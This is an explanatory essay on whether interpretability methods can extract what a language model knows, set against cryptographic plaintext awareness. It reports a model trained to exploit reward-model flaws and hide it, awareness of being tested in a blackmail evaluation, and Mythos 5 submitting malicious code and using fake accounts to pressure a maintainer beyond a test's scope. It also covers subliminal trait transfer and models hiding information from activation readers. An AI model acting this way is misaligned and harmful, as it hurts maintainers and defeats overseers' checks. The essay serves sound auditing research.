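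Computational PA2 has the same weakness, because an extractor can return a random message unnoticed when nobody can decrypt C0. The manipulations of Opus show that the descriptions track something, so the descriptions are better than a random message. But the manipulations don't show that "the model believes it is being tested" is the right name for what they track. The method also missed known cases in an evaluation where the model could blackmail an engineer. The model openly mentioned its awareness in more responses there than the descriptions showed it in.

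### Secrets that researchers planted

Researchers can be sure of the true answer if it was deliberately trained into the model. To test their descriptions in an audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. It had learned of 52 such flaws from fabricated documents, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

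An AI agent that could talk to the model and read the descriptions sometimes identified the cause of its behaviour without seeing any training data, which success had depended on in earlier work. But the result depended on which layer the descriptions came from. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned flaws in reward models, while those from a later layer named some of the individual preferences but not what connected them. An auditor who didn't already know the secret could easily pick the later layer and have no reason to think anything was missing.

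Most of the planted secrets also come from a narrow round of extra training, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have tried the word game on other models, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses 20 secret words for each of four open models. Reusing the game makes results easier to compare, but it tells us less about a secret of an unknown kind.

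Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced one problem that nobody had planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions referred to that language long before the model wrote anything in it, as if the user were secretly a Russian speaker. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Because this confirmation came from a source independent of the descriptions, it is better evidence than another high score on a planted secret.

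### Asking the model separately

The model itself can also serve as the extractor. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

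Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation, observed what the model did, and asked it directly about the scope of the task. The researchers wrote the scenario, so they knew whom it presented as a real person. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

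By the cryptographic definition, Mythos 5 knew that the attack would be harmful, because a small change to its input made it output the answer. But this doesn't show that it had reached that conclusion during the attack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question lets a model combine clues it hadn't put together before. And during the replays, Mythos 5 often concluded in its written reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated.

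The same model gave one answer while carrying out the task and another when asked about it. A ciphertext has only one correct decryption, so an extractor that gave two would be wrong at least once. Here, the model's answer about harm was correct, but the model didn't act on it. We can learn a lot about whether a model can recognise a harmful action by asking it, but in this case the answer was a poor guide to whether it would take that action.

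An output can also have effects that its text doesn't reveal. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and then had it generate sequences of numbers that didn't mention cats. A student model trained on these sequences sometimes picked up the obsession. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that researchers have found this effect with several OpenAI models, Qwen and Gemma. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of added weights.

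In this experiment the student is the closest thing to an extractor. It receives only the numbers, and the correct answer is the trait in the teacher's instruction. That instruction contains the word "cats", so anyone reading the prompt could easily name the trait, but the experiment doesn't test whether the teacher knows that its numbers will pass the trait on. If the effect depends on LoRA, the numbers have no fixed content to extract, because what a student learns from them depends on the training method.

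### Average accuracy and hidden errors

All these experiments report averages over cases that the researchers chose. The proof that plaintext awareness prevents chosen-ciphertext attacks requires an extractor that is almost never wrong, even on ciphertexts an attacker has designed to make it fail. If an extractor for a language model were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 outputs.

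The errors may also not be independent, because a model that had learned to hide something might produce exactly the outputs on which the extractor fails. The Gemma models in the word game had learned not to say their secret words, but nobody had trained them to keep the words out of their activations. Success with them is therefore weak evidence about a model under pressure to hide information from methods that read its activations.

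An extractor that is usually wrong can still be useful if someone can check its answers. An oracle with a 21% chance of naming the secret word on each of ten independent attempts would name it at least once about 91% of the time. An auditor could then compare the candidates with the model's hints. The OAEP extractor also tries many wrong pairs of hash queries before it recognises the right one. In the investigation of the Russian responses, the training data provided a comparable check. Nobody yet has such a check for a claim that a model believes it is being tested.
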